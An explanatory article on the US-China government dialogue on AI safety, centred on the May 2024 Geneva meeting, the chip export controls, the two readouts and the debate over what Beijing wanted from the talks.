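# The US-China dialogue on AI safety: the Geneva meeting of 2024 and the dispute over China's motives

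## Who talks to whom about AI, and how the talks were agreed

The US-China dialogue on AI safety is the official contact between the governments of the United States and China about the risks of artificial intelligence. It began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when delegations from both sides met but reached no agreement. In 2026 the two governments agreed to open a new dialogue. Analysts disagree about why Beijing takes part. Some think the Chinese leadership wants limits on AI development, including China's own. Others think it has other aims, chiefly to close the gap between Chinese and American AI. Both camps draw on statements from the months before Geneva. Those statements are hard for a newcomer to follow without knowing which agencies handle AI in each capital, what Washington had done about chips, and what the Chinese word for "safety" covers.

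### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who attends. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 2 talks bring together only private experts, many of them retired officials or generals, and Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with private experts. Geneva was the first Track 1 meeting on AI between the two countries, but unofficial ones were already common. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, cites a count of eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between 2022 and the spring of 2024. Only two of them dealt specifically with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models then available. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and few from AI companies or laboratories.

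One series of Track 2 talks began to cover AI in about 2018. Two American participants described it to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*: Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an unnamed former senior official. The former official recalled that the Chinese side preferred to begin with broad principles, so the group worked through invented incidents instead. In one, a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" kills a pilot from the other country, and the country that owns it insists that the algorithm was at fault. The group concluded that nobody would believe this unless that country had done a great deal beforehand to show how it tested its weapons. The group then discussed definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and standards for testing and for investigating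 accidents.

Talks like these bind nobody. They are useful to a government because it can adopt or disown an idea that no official proposed. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who takes part in another such series, says in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability". The talks are less separate from government than the label suggests, though. The Americans in Shanahan's group met Pentagon officials before their session in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. The former official assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information for Chinese intelligence.

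An anonymous participant also told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the presidents' agenda in November 2023 without Track 2 work to make officials comfortable with the subject. The participant has a stake in the value of such meetings, and no official confirms the claim in the article. The claim is compatible with China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), which mentions months of preparation between representatives of the two countries before the presidents met.

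### The agencies on each side

Three bodies matter most in Washington, and all three sent people to Geneva. The National Security Council, whose staff work for the president in the White House, coordinates the departments and decides what the United States wants from a meeting. The State Department conducts the diplomacy and has had an ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy since 2022. The Commerce Department has two jobs that can conflict, since it discusses AI safety with Chinese officials while restricting chip sales to their country. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote the main American guidance on managing AI risk, a voluntary framework published in 2023, and its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips American companies may sell to China.

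Responsibility in Beijing is spread more widely. Two Foreign Ministry departments have a claim on the subject. The Americas department (formally the Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs) manages relations with Washington as a whole, so its diplomats handle AI alongside Taiwan, trade and sanctions. The arms control department deals with weapons treaties and with military technology at the United Nations. The Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body, ranks above the ministry. It serves the commission through which the Party leadership directs foreign policy. In November 2023 Wang Yi was both director of that office and foreign minister.

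The other Chinese bodies deal mainly with domestic matters. The Ministry of Science and Technology plans and funds research, and an expert committee under it issued China's first set of principles for AI governance in 2019. The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet, including the chatbots that companies offer to the Chinese public. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reported that one of the administration's directors suggested in November 2023 building China's new international AI proposals into technical standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the telecommunications and electronics industries, including chipmakers. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments. A shortage of advanced chips affects the everyday work of both the industry ministry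 and the commission.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The United States was already restricting the hardware on which companies train AI models when the governments began to prepare talks on AI risk. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced that sellers would need a licence to send China the most advanced computing chips, goods for Chinese supercomputers, and many of the machines that make chips. The bureau expects to refuse licences (a "presumption of denial") for Chinese-owned factories that make logic chips of the most advanced designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a smaller number stands for a newer process), working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. Americans also need a licence to help such factories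 develop or produce chips. A year later, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) closed gaps in these rules. It dropped a test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which had let manufacturers sell China versions slowed down on that measure alone, and added a test of computing power relative to the chip's size. It also extended the licence requirement to purchases anywhere in the world by companies with headquarters in China, so that a foreign subsidiary could no longer buy what its parent could not.

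Washington gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. It said Chinese forces could use the chips to design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and the police could use them for surveillance. Beijing calls the military argument a pretext and says the real aim is to hold back the Chinese economy. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, a transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Mao accuses the United States of defending its "sci-tech hegemony" and using export controls to "wantonly block and hobble Chinese enterprises". A news agency translation carried by The Independent renders the last phrase as "maliciously block and suppress". After the second round, the Commerce Ministry in Beijing complained, according to China Daily, that Washington had overstretched the idea of national security. American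 officials describe the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few items, and Beijing replies that the yard is not small. Beijing can point to the 2022 announcement, in which one of the bureau's own officials cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, although she immediately tied it to surveillance and military modernisation.

### From the Global AI Governance Initiative to Woodside

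On 18 October 2023, the day after the second round of controls, Xi Jinping announced a set of Chinese proposals for governing AI worldwide at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering for China's overseas infrastructure programme (Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Beijing had presumably drafted the proposals before the new rules came out, so the date alone is weak evidence that they were a response. But the first controls were then a year old, and one passage fits them closely. In the full text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), Beijing opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also wants all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their social system, and AI technologies to be available on open-source terms.

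Alongside its complaints about chips, the Initiative contains a good deal about risk. In it, Beijing proposes testing AI systems according to how dangerous they are, asks developers to make them easier to explain and predict, and wants AI to remain "always" under human control. Beijing also supports United Nations discussions of an international institution to govern AI, which critics read as a bid for influence over the rules.

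The British government held the first AI Safety Summit two weeks later, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. China's presence was controversial in Britain. Liz Truss, the former prime minister, criticised her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China, and Sunak answered that no serious strategy for AI could leave out a leading AI power. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) described Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, sharing the stage with Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology. Wu told the summit that all nations had a right to develop and use AI. One American analyst took this as a reference to the new chip restrictions, which Raimondo had announced a fortnight earlier.

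The United States and China both signed the summit's statement, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and lists a failure to keep systems in line with human intentions among the possible causes of harm. By signing, China acknowledged the kind of danger that people in AI safety worry about most. The declaration required little of China, however. Its signatories promised to share research and to develop policies suited to the risks, but they set no limit on what anyone may build, and each country may take its own approach.

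Joe Biden and Xi then met on 15 November at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Each side published its own summary, or readout, of the closed meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders affirmed the need "to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve ..." through talks between the governments. The corresponding line in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) promises "dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI". That line does not mention risk, safety or advanced systems. Wang Yi gave the press a longer list of results that night, and the ministry's account, *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes Reached* (2023), puts the AI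 talks under "global governance", next to climate change.

The two governments had therefore agreed to meet without publicly agreeing on the meeting's purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the result modest, noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear, and found the Chinese wording vaguer than the American. American reporters described the talks more specifically. Chalfant (2023), in *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*, wrote of "expert discussions" on safety and risks, whereas both official texts promise only talks between governments, which diplomats without technical training could hold.

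Chips also came up at Woodside. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Biden that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and that stifling the country's technology would deprive its people of their "right to development". The same readout has him listing AI, along with trade and agriculture, as a field for "mutually beneficial cooperation". The presidents also agreed to separate consultations about export controls, which gave Beijing another place to raise the matter. The two sides described these consultations differently. The White House promised to discuss "export control enforcement", meaning how to apply the rules, while Wang listed only "export control", which leaves room to argue about the rules themselves.

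### Anquan

The two sides' statements are hard to compare partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It is used for both hard hats (*anquan* hats) and national security (national *anquan*), so "AI safety" and "AI security" are usually the same phrase in Chinese. Officials also use the word for political security, which means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may be referring to a model that escapes its developers' control, a stolen database, or a chatbot that says something unacceptable about the Party.

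An English reader sees only the translator's choice of "safety", "security" or both. Camp and Bachman give one of the 2019 principles as "secure/safe and controllable". The official English version of the Global AI Governance Initiative uses "security" throughout, and at one point makes "ensuring social security" a condition of AI development. The phrase refers to the safety and order of society. A few lines later, Beijing objects to the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". An American negotiator would regard these as matters of censorship or propaganda, not AI safety.

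In the Chinese readout from Woodside, the line on the AI talks contains neither "safety" nor "security", so translation does not explain this difference from the US readout.

People in the unofficial talks have spent years on such problems. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until each published its definition, and that the Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system". The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the Track 2 series in which Edelman takes part since about 2019. They publish a shared glossary of AI terms in instalments, which Camp and Bachman consider a particularly useful product of the unofficial talks. Private experts write the glossary, and neither government has to use its definitions.

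## The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Six months passed between the Woodside summit and the first talks. NY1 (2024) reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi agreed in Bangkok in January to hold the talks in the spring. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral dates the agreement to April, when Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, was in Beijing. Both accounts can be right if Sullivan and Wang chose the season and Blinken and Wang confirmed the plan. The talks took place behind closed doors, so outsiders know about them only from the announcements beforehand, the readouts afterwards and a handful of press reports.

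### The briefing in Washington

On Friday 10 May, American officials briefed reporters by telephone on condition of anonymity. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), one of them described the goals as "scoped to be focused on risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems". He expected no "deliverables", or concrete results. The two sides would exchange views on the technical risks of AI and raise their concerns. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), the officials also ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research, and said that American "technology protection policies", which include the chip controls, were "not up for negotiation".

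Each delegation would mostly explain how its country handles AI risk, how it defines "risk" and "safety", and what it thinks about international governance (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*). The Americans planned to present their requirement for safety tests and the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading AI companies (Keaten, 2024, *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*).

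Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they had aims besides reducing shared risks. They said they would complain about China's rapid use of AI in its armed forces and security services, which they believed undermined the security of the United States and its allies. They had consulted those allies and told NY1 and other outlets that they wanted to give Beijing a "unified message". In Han's report, a second official said that much of the world would find the American approach to AI more credible if it saw Washington "engaging seriously with the PRC" on safety.

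Some reports made the agenda sound narrower than the officials had. *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024) listed nuclear arsenals, election interference and Chinese hacking as subjects that would probably not come up. The officials explicitly excluded only election interference, which one said was "not specifically on the agenda" (Breaking Defense, 2024). Asked about hacking, the official said the White House did not get involved in law enforcement, but promised a discussion of each side's concerns. Asked whether nuclear weapons would have priority, an official told reporters to expect "the full range of risks" and declined to go further.

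### The announcement in Beijing

The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the meeting on 13 May in a notice carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The ministry said the governments would discuss, "as agreed by the two sides", "the technological risks of AI, global governance and other issues of respective concern". In its own statement that day, the White House mentioned only one subject, how the two governments "understand and seek to address the risks of advanced AI systems".

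Beijing's agenda looks wider than Washington's but does not conflict with it. American officials had told reporters that international governance would come up and that each side could raise its concerns. The phrase "respective concern" suited both governments because Washington could bring up Chinese military AI and Beijing could bring up chips without either accepting that the other's complaint belonged in a meeting about risk. They differed over what a complaint could lead to, as the Americans were ready to hear about export controls but had said publicly that they would not bargain over them.

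Ryan Hass directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution and once worked in government on such meetings. In the 2026 podcast with Edelman, he called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. He did not say how he knew. The claim that the meeting was unprepared is hard to reconcile with the briefings, in which officials described a series of conversations with the Chinese about the agenda and goals. The claim about different expectations is more plausible, because two governments can agree on a list of topics and still disagree about which one matters. The announcements of 13 May are consistent with such a disagreement.

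### Seven hours in a hotel

The delegations met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to an account in The Japan Times. It is unclear why they chose Geneva. Associated Press' *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* cites only the city's reputation as a home of diplomacy and United Nations agencies.

Two officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The other American delegates came from those two bodies and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Americas department, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from his ministry, the science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration,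 the National Development and Reform Commission, and the Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Neither government listed participants from a defence ministry, a company or a laboratory.

The governments' lists match, though not every newspaper printed them in full. China Daily's *Beijing, Washington take steps to raise awareness on AI* (Zhang, 2024) leaves out the Party office. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) includes it, as does the Chinese original, so China Daily probably just shortened the list.

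In the days before the meeting, reports that drew on the American briefing, including Han's and a Washington Post article preserved on Longterm Wiki, named only two Chinese participants, the Foreign Ministry and the state planner, but six Chinese bodies attended. Beijing may have enlarged its delegation late, or the American officials may have mentioned only the members they thought important. A late change would lend some support to Hass's complaint about preparation. Americans later often cited the make-up of the Chinese team to explain why the talks achieved so little.

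*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the participants "mid-level officials". This is more accurate than "high-level", the term reporters often used. A director-general in a Chinese ministry ranks below its vice ministers, and Beijing had sent a vice minister to the Bletchley summit six months earlier.

### The two readouts

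Both governments published readouts of the meeting on 15 May. The American readout is a statement by Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson, and is now in the Biden White House archive. The Americas department of China's Foreign Ministry posted the Chinese readout on WeChat, and Geopolitechs reproduces it with an English translation.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
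|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI's technological risks, global governance, other issues of respective concern |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development, in developing and developed countries | Economic and social development |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | People-centred; beneficial, safe and fair |
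| International rules | Continue to build global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United Nations as the main channel; a framework and standards with broad consensus |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions on China in AI |
| What the presidents had agreed | To convene government experts on the risks of advanced AI systems | An "important consensus", contents not given |
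| What comes next | The United States affirms the need for open lines of communication | Both sides will keep working to carry out the presidents' consensus |

Both governments describe a constructive exchange about AI risk and present AI as useful for development as well as dangerous. Only Beijing, however, reports anything that the two sides affirmed together in Geneva. In the last paragraph of its readout, both sides recognise that AI brings opportunities and risks, and recommit themselves to what Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco. Neither point is new. Some of the coverage overstated this passage. According to the summary above *China-US artificial intelligence talks ‘deep, professional and constructive’*, by Zhuang, Han and Sim, officials from both countries affirmed a commitment to reduce AI risks, but the Chinese text contains no such promise. The American readout mentions what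 the two presidents affirmed at Woodside, but attributes the only affirmation it reports from Geneva to the United States alone.

A readout is a press release in which a government chooses what its public, allies and critics should see, so a subject's absence from one readout is poor evidence that nobody raised it. Beijing left out the American charge of misuse and Washington left out the Chinese protest, but both complaints almost certainly came up. Neither government has an obvious reason to invent a complaint, and American officials had announced theirs in advance. The omissions show that neither government wanted to publicise an accusation against itself.

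They do not show what the accusations were. Keaten and Chan (2024) note in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Watson did not explain what she meant by misuse or who else was guilty of it. Their article also describes China's digital surveillance, but the reporters added that as background. The telephone briefing points more towards military and national security uses. The word "including" implies other offenders, who could be anyone from criminals to a third government.

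The Chinese protest is just as short. In one sentence, the Chinese side states its "solemn position" on American restrictions, according to the translation in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). English versions translate the word after "restrictions" variously as "pressure", "suppression" and "repression", and none mentions chips. RSIS takes the sentence as a clear reference to export controls, and it surely includes them. But Biden had also ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023, and Reuters had reported days before the meeting that his administration was considering restrictions on access to the most advanced American models. Yang could have been referring to these as well.

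This sentence matters a good deal in the dispute over China's motives, but it is weak evidence either way. Chinese diplomats protest against American restrictions at most meetings, so the delegation would probably have delivered the same line whether it had come for a serious talk about risk or chiefly to get the controls lifted. The readout does not show whether the protest took five minutes or half the day, or whether the Chinese side offered anything in exchange.

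The difference over the United Nations is more substantial. Beijing wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, and Washington did not mention it. Keaten and Chan observe that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. China-US Focus gives this as one reason for Beijing's position, and adds that the position appeals to developing countries without large AI companies of their own. In March 2024 Washington had led a General Assembly resolution on AI, which China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored, so its silence in May is better read as a refusal to name any one forum as the main one than as avoidance of the UN. The American line about benefits for "developing and developed countries alike" is aimed at the same audience as Beijing's line about the UN, which fits the second official's remark about credibility abroad.

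Both governments signalled, in different words, that they were willing to meet again. Washington wrote of "open lines of communication". Beijing did not, but this is weak evidence that it was less eager to continue, because it called the event the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, which presupposes others. The American text has no number for the meeting and no name for the series.

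The Chinese readout, like Beijing's account of Woodside, does not mention "advanced" systems, which Washington had stressed at every stage. Apart from Chhabra's job title, *anquan* appears only in the phrase "beneficial, safe and fair", and the context does not show whether the writers meant accidents, attacks or political trouble. Beijing may have been unwilling to confine the discussion to frontier AI, where American companies led and any limits would have fallen mainly on them. Or it may simply have kept to its standard vocabulary.

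According to the American readout, Biden and Xi had affirmed at Woodside the need to convene "government experts". Neither the White House's original account of that agreement nor its statement of 13 May mentioned experts. The word may be a loose paraphrase, or it may be an indirect comment on the people Beijing had sent.

Beijing's third agenda item was *gezi guanqie*, issues of "respective" concern, meaning issues that each side raises for itself. The translations in Geopolitechs and Global Times render this as issues of "mutual" concern, as does *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026). The English therefore suggests that the two governments shared more concerns than the Chinese wording implies.

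Chinese state media gave the grievance more space than the readout did. In Global Times, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took the American briefing as proof that Washington's hardliners would not change. In Zhang's article, Yang Mingjie, the president of a research institute in Beijing, warned of leading nations putting up "walls" and "yards", and another analyst said a role for the UN would stop some countries using AI to "suppress, frustrate and encircle" others. These commentators were not negotiators, but their remarks show how the Chinese press connected rules for AI with access to technology, and why a delegation that came home without protesting would have been hard to explain.

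### Military AI

Both governments said the Geneva meeting was about AI risk in general, and Washington added an emphasis on advanced systems. Neither readout mentions armed forces or weapons, and neither delegation included anyone from a defence ministry. The official record therefore does not support a 2026 article in Tech Policy Press that describes the meeting as "focused on AI military applications". Breaking Defense, which covers the military, noted that the officials on the telephone call did not mention the American declaration on responsible military use of AI, which some 53 countries had signed and China had not. The officials instead grouped the talks with civilian discussions of AI safety.

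Military questions were part of the meeting. Nextgov reported beforehand that the delegates would discuss AI's roles in military and national security matters. The Japan Times reported afterwards that officials from both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. This is the only report of common ground on a specific danger, and it appears in neither readout. Perhaps neither government wanted to publicise a topic on which they had reached no agreement. American officials had declined before the meeting to say whether a pledge on nuclear weapons was likely. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han before the talks that he did not expect them to cover military uses in any depth. He said China's policy experts favoured keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons but the leadership found the topic "politically unappealing".

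The wording "touched on military applications" would therefore be accurate. The mistake is understandable, because the article traces the Geneva meeting to the Brookings and Tsinghua talks, which are about AI in national security, and because the one joint statement Biden and Xi made on AI risk, in November 2024, concerned nuclear weapons.

### The outcome

The meeting ended without a joint statement, a joint project or a date for a second round. US officials had promised only an exchange of views, so the meeting was not a failure by their standard. RSIS called it a positive sign given the state of relations and a precedent for later talks. Less than a month after the meeting, Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the United States wanted to continue. According to China-US Focus, the governments could, for example, exchange information about how each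 aligns frontier AI with human values, meaning how developers get a model to act as people intend.

Later assessments are less favourable. Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Sun, writing on the Chinese side in the same month, credits the meeting with making AI a standing item in talks between the governments. Neither government's readout supports so firm a claim, and the two governments had not scheduled the next meeting that a standing item would require.

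The public documents also don't show how the seven hours were divided, who spoke besides the chairs, which Chinese uses of AI the Americans objected to, or how either side answered the other's complaint. The most important gap is what the Chinese delegation asked for. China-US Focus reported in June 2024 that the delegation tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology and proposed joint research and development in AI. If so, Yang's team asked for what Washington had publicly refused four days earlier. But the article names no source for this, and the Chinese readout records only a protest. Singer also says the Chinese envoys wanted export controls lifted, but doesn't mention any offer of joint research.

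## How the two delegations differed

Americans often attribute the Geneva meeting's lack of results to a mismatch between the two delegations. This can mean that the governments sent different kinds of people, wanted to discuss different subjects, or hoped for different results, or that one of them had far more to bargain with. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though writers tend to treat them as one. For example, a government may send diplomats to a meeting even when the technical subject worries it a great deal, and two teams of engineers may arrive with instructions to ask for incompatible things.

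### People

In the most common account, American technical experts sat opposite Chinese diplomats. Singer, writing the day before Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Two months later, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because of a "mismatch" between Beijing's political officials and the American team of technical experts, headed by Chhabra and Center.

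Going by their jobs, Chhabra and Center were technology policy officials, not technical experts. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) identifies another American participant, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department. Neither Singer nor MacCarthy and Schonander name a scientist or engineer on the American side. There may have been some, since the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute in the months before the meeting to test advanced models. But Commerce also runs the chip controls, and the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names only the departments, so the people from Commerce could have been model testers, export control officials or a mixture.

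The description of the Chinese team is harder to defend. Of the six Chinese bodies that attended, only the Foreign Ministry and the Party's foreign affairs office deal mainly with foreign policy. The other four were domestic agencies, and each sent at least one person. If each side had roughly nine people, as The Japan Times (2024) reports, foreign policy officials held at most about five of the Chinese seats.

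An official's employer is only a rough guide to what the official knows. A science ministry can send an engineer or somebody from its international office, and neither government's list names anyone below the heads of delegation. Officials who attend a meeting also don't always get to speak. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, written by a Chinese analyst in May 2026 from public information, describes the technical agencies as having attended in support of the Foreign Ministry. If the specialists stayed quiet while a diplomat talked, the Americans would have left with much the same impression that Singer reports.

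The difference between the heads of delegation is better established. Two officials who worked on technology full time led the US delegation, while the diplomat responsible for China's overall relations with the United States led the Chinese one.

People who build frontier models were missing from both sides. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that much of the expertise on AI safety in both countries sits outside government, in companies, universities and research organisations. Three weeks after Geneva, Xu and Sun (2024) complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that the unofficial talks had the same shortage, and argued that scientists would turn political negotiation into technical problem-solving. That may be too hopeful for official talks, because delegates follow instructions, and an engineer told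 to bring up the chip controls would have done so.

Time may matter as much as training. The officials in Geneva had seven hours. The unofficial group that met in Thailand that month got as far as testing standards with a retired general among its leading Americans, but it had been discussing AI for about six years.

### Agenda

The two governments' stated agendas overlapped. Both announced a discussion of AI's risks, and both expected complaints. The evidence that they wanted to discuss different things comes mainly from people who attended the meeting.

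Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI, meaning systems that escape human control, as academic and almost theoretical, then quickly turned the conversation to export controls. In a September 2026 interview with American public radio, published as WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center called the Chinese delegates professional and courteous, but said they chose not to take AI risk seriously and followed "their standard diplomatic playbook". He said the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously, while the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

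These accounts indicate how much of the day the Chinese protest took up, which the readouts do not. If the four attendees are right, the protest was more than a brief, obligatory statement by Yang's team. The accounts also agree with each other, although Center could be one of the four, so they may not be independent.

An obvious weakness of these accounts is that they probably all come from the American side. The newspaper does not give the nationality of its four sources, but the only participant it names is American, and no member of the Chinese delegation seems to have described the meeting in public. The American accounts also date from 2026, when new talks were in prospect and the speakers had advice to give about them. Center advised keeping expectations low and verifying anything that China agreed to.

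The contrast between the delegations may also have sharpened in memory. The Los Angeles Times reported that the American delegation arrived with high hopes, which the Chinese abruptly dashed. But four days before the meeting, American officials had told reporters to expect no concrete results. The later account implies a greater disappointment than the earlier one, though both may be true, since officials often play down in public what they hope for in private.

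Nine days after the meeting, The Japan Times reported that both sides wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. That is compatible with these later accounts, because a delegation can believe that a faulty warning system might start a war and still find it far-fetched that a model would escape its developers' control. Center's remark that the Chinese did not take "the AI risk" seriously is therefore probably too broad. The testimony supports a narrower claim, that they did not take seriously the risk the Americans most wanted to discuss.

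Center also said that the two sides met in Geneva "to try and frame an agenda", which gives some support to Ryan Hass's complaint on the Brookings Institution podcast that the meeting was badly prepared. Months of contact had produced a list of topics, but if Center is right, the two governments still had to decide at the meeting what the talks were for, and both would share the blame for that.

### Purpose

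Much of the argument about what Beijing wanted from the meeting starts from the choice of Yang Tao to lead the Chinese delegation. The Geopolitechs analyst noted in May 2024 that the Foreign Ministry's Americas department led the delegation, although its arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. He inferred that Beijing saw the talks chiefly as part of its relations with the United States, as it sees climate talks, and that AI safety came second. He thought the Americans had come for a professional exchange about risk. His 2026 article calls the AI talks a "cooperation pillar" of the relationship.

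Rivals can meet on climate while they quarrel about most other things, and the meetings help keep the relationship steady even when they produce little. A government that wants this steadiness gains something just by attending, and it can show anger by cancelling. Kimmel recalls that Beijing suspended climate talks, along with several military and law enforcement dialogues, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. If AI talks serve the same purpose, Beijing will hold or drop them according to the state of the relationship, however dangerous AI is at the time.

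Other evidence fits this reading. In November 2023 Wang Yi listed the AI talks next to climate change, and the Chinese readout from Geneva ends by returning to what the presidents agreed. But Yang's department is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published lists give only "Ministry of Foreign Affairs", and an arms control official may have attended without leading. The Americans also described the meeting partly in the same terms. In their readout, as quoted by Geopolitechs, they called open communication on AI risk "an important part of responsibly managing competition".

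Washington had other purposes too, some of them closer to Beijing's than Center's account suggests. American officials said they hoped to prevent a "miscalculation" that could lead to unintended conflict, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a summary of the press coverage. They also wanted to look credible to other countries. On the day of the meeting, the Associated Press reported that American technology experts thought it might offer a glimpse of Beijing's thinking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials similarly recommended the new talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

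Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment attributed much the same aims to Beijing, telling the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI and to present itself as a responsible power with a leading role in setting rules. Both governments, then, wanted to learn about each other and make a good impression on everyone else. Kimmel adds that both may sometimes want talks that produce no results, for instance to have something to announce after a difficult summit or to delay binding rules.

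The two delegations differed over what else they wanted. The Americans came to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI systems and to find out whether the Chinese shared their concern. Beijing was equally specific only about American restrictions and the role of the United Nations. Center contrasts a side that took the mandate seriously with one that sought advantage. This leaves out the advantages Washington was seeking, but Center is right that it was the Americans who wanted to spend the day on frontier AI.

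### Bargaining position

In May 2024 American companies had the best AI models, and the US government decided whether Chinese companies could buy the best chips. China had less to offer. It could promise to take certain risks seriously or to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, but the United States had said it was not seeking commitments at this meeting and would not ease its export controls in exchange for them. The Chinese delegation therefore had no obvious way to improve its position by cooperating.

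Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". The suspicion has some logic, because China is behind. If both countries agreed to hold back the most advanced AI while the chip controls stayed in force, China would lose the chance to overtake the United States. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

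The Los Angeles Times also describes nearly the opposite danger for Washington, which is that Beijing could secure easier terms by saying that it is behind. Some Americans now think it did this when it joined the World Trade Organization and in cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. Weakness can therefore lead a government to refuse limits or to ask for looser ones, even if it does not think the technology is safe. Beijing could not have sought easier terms in Geneva, because Washington had not proposed any.

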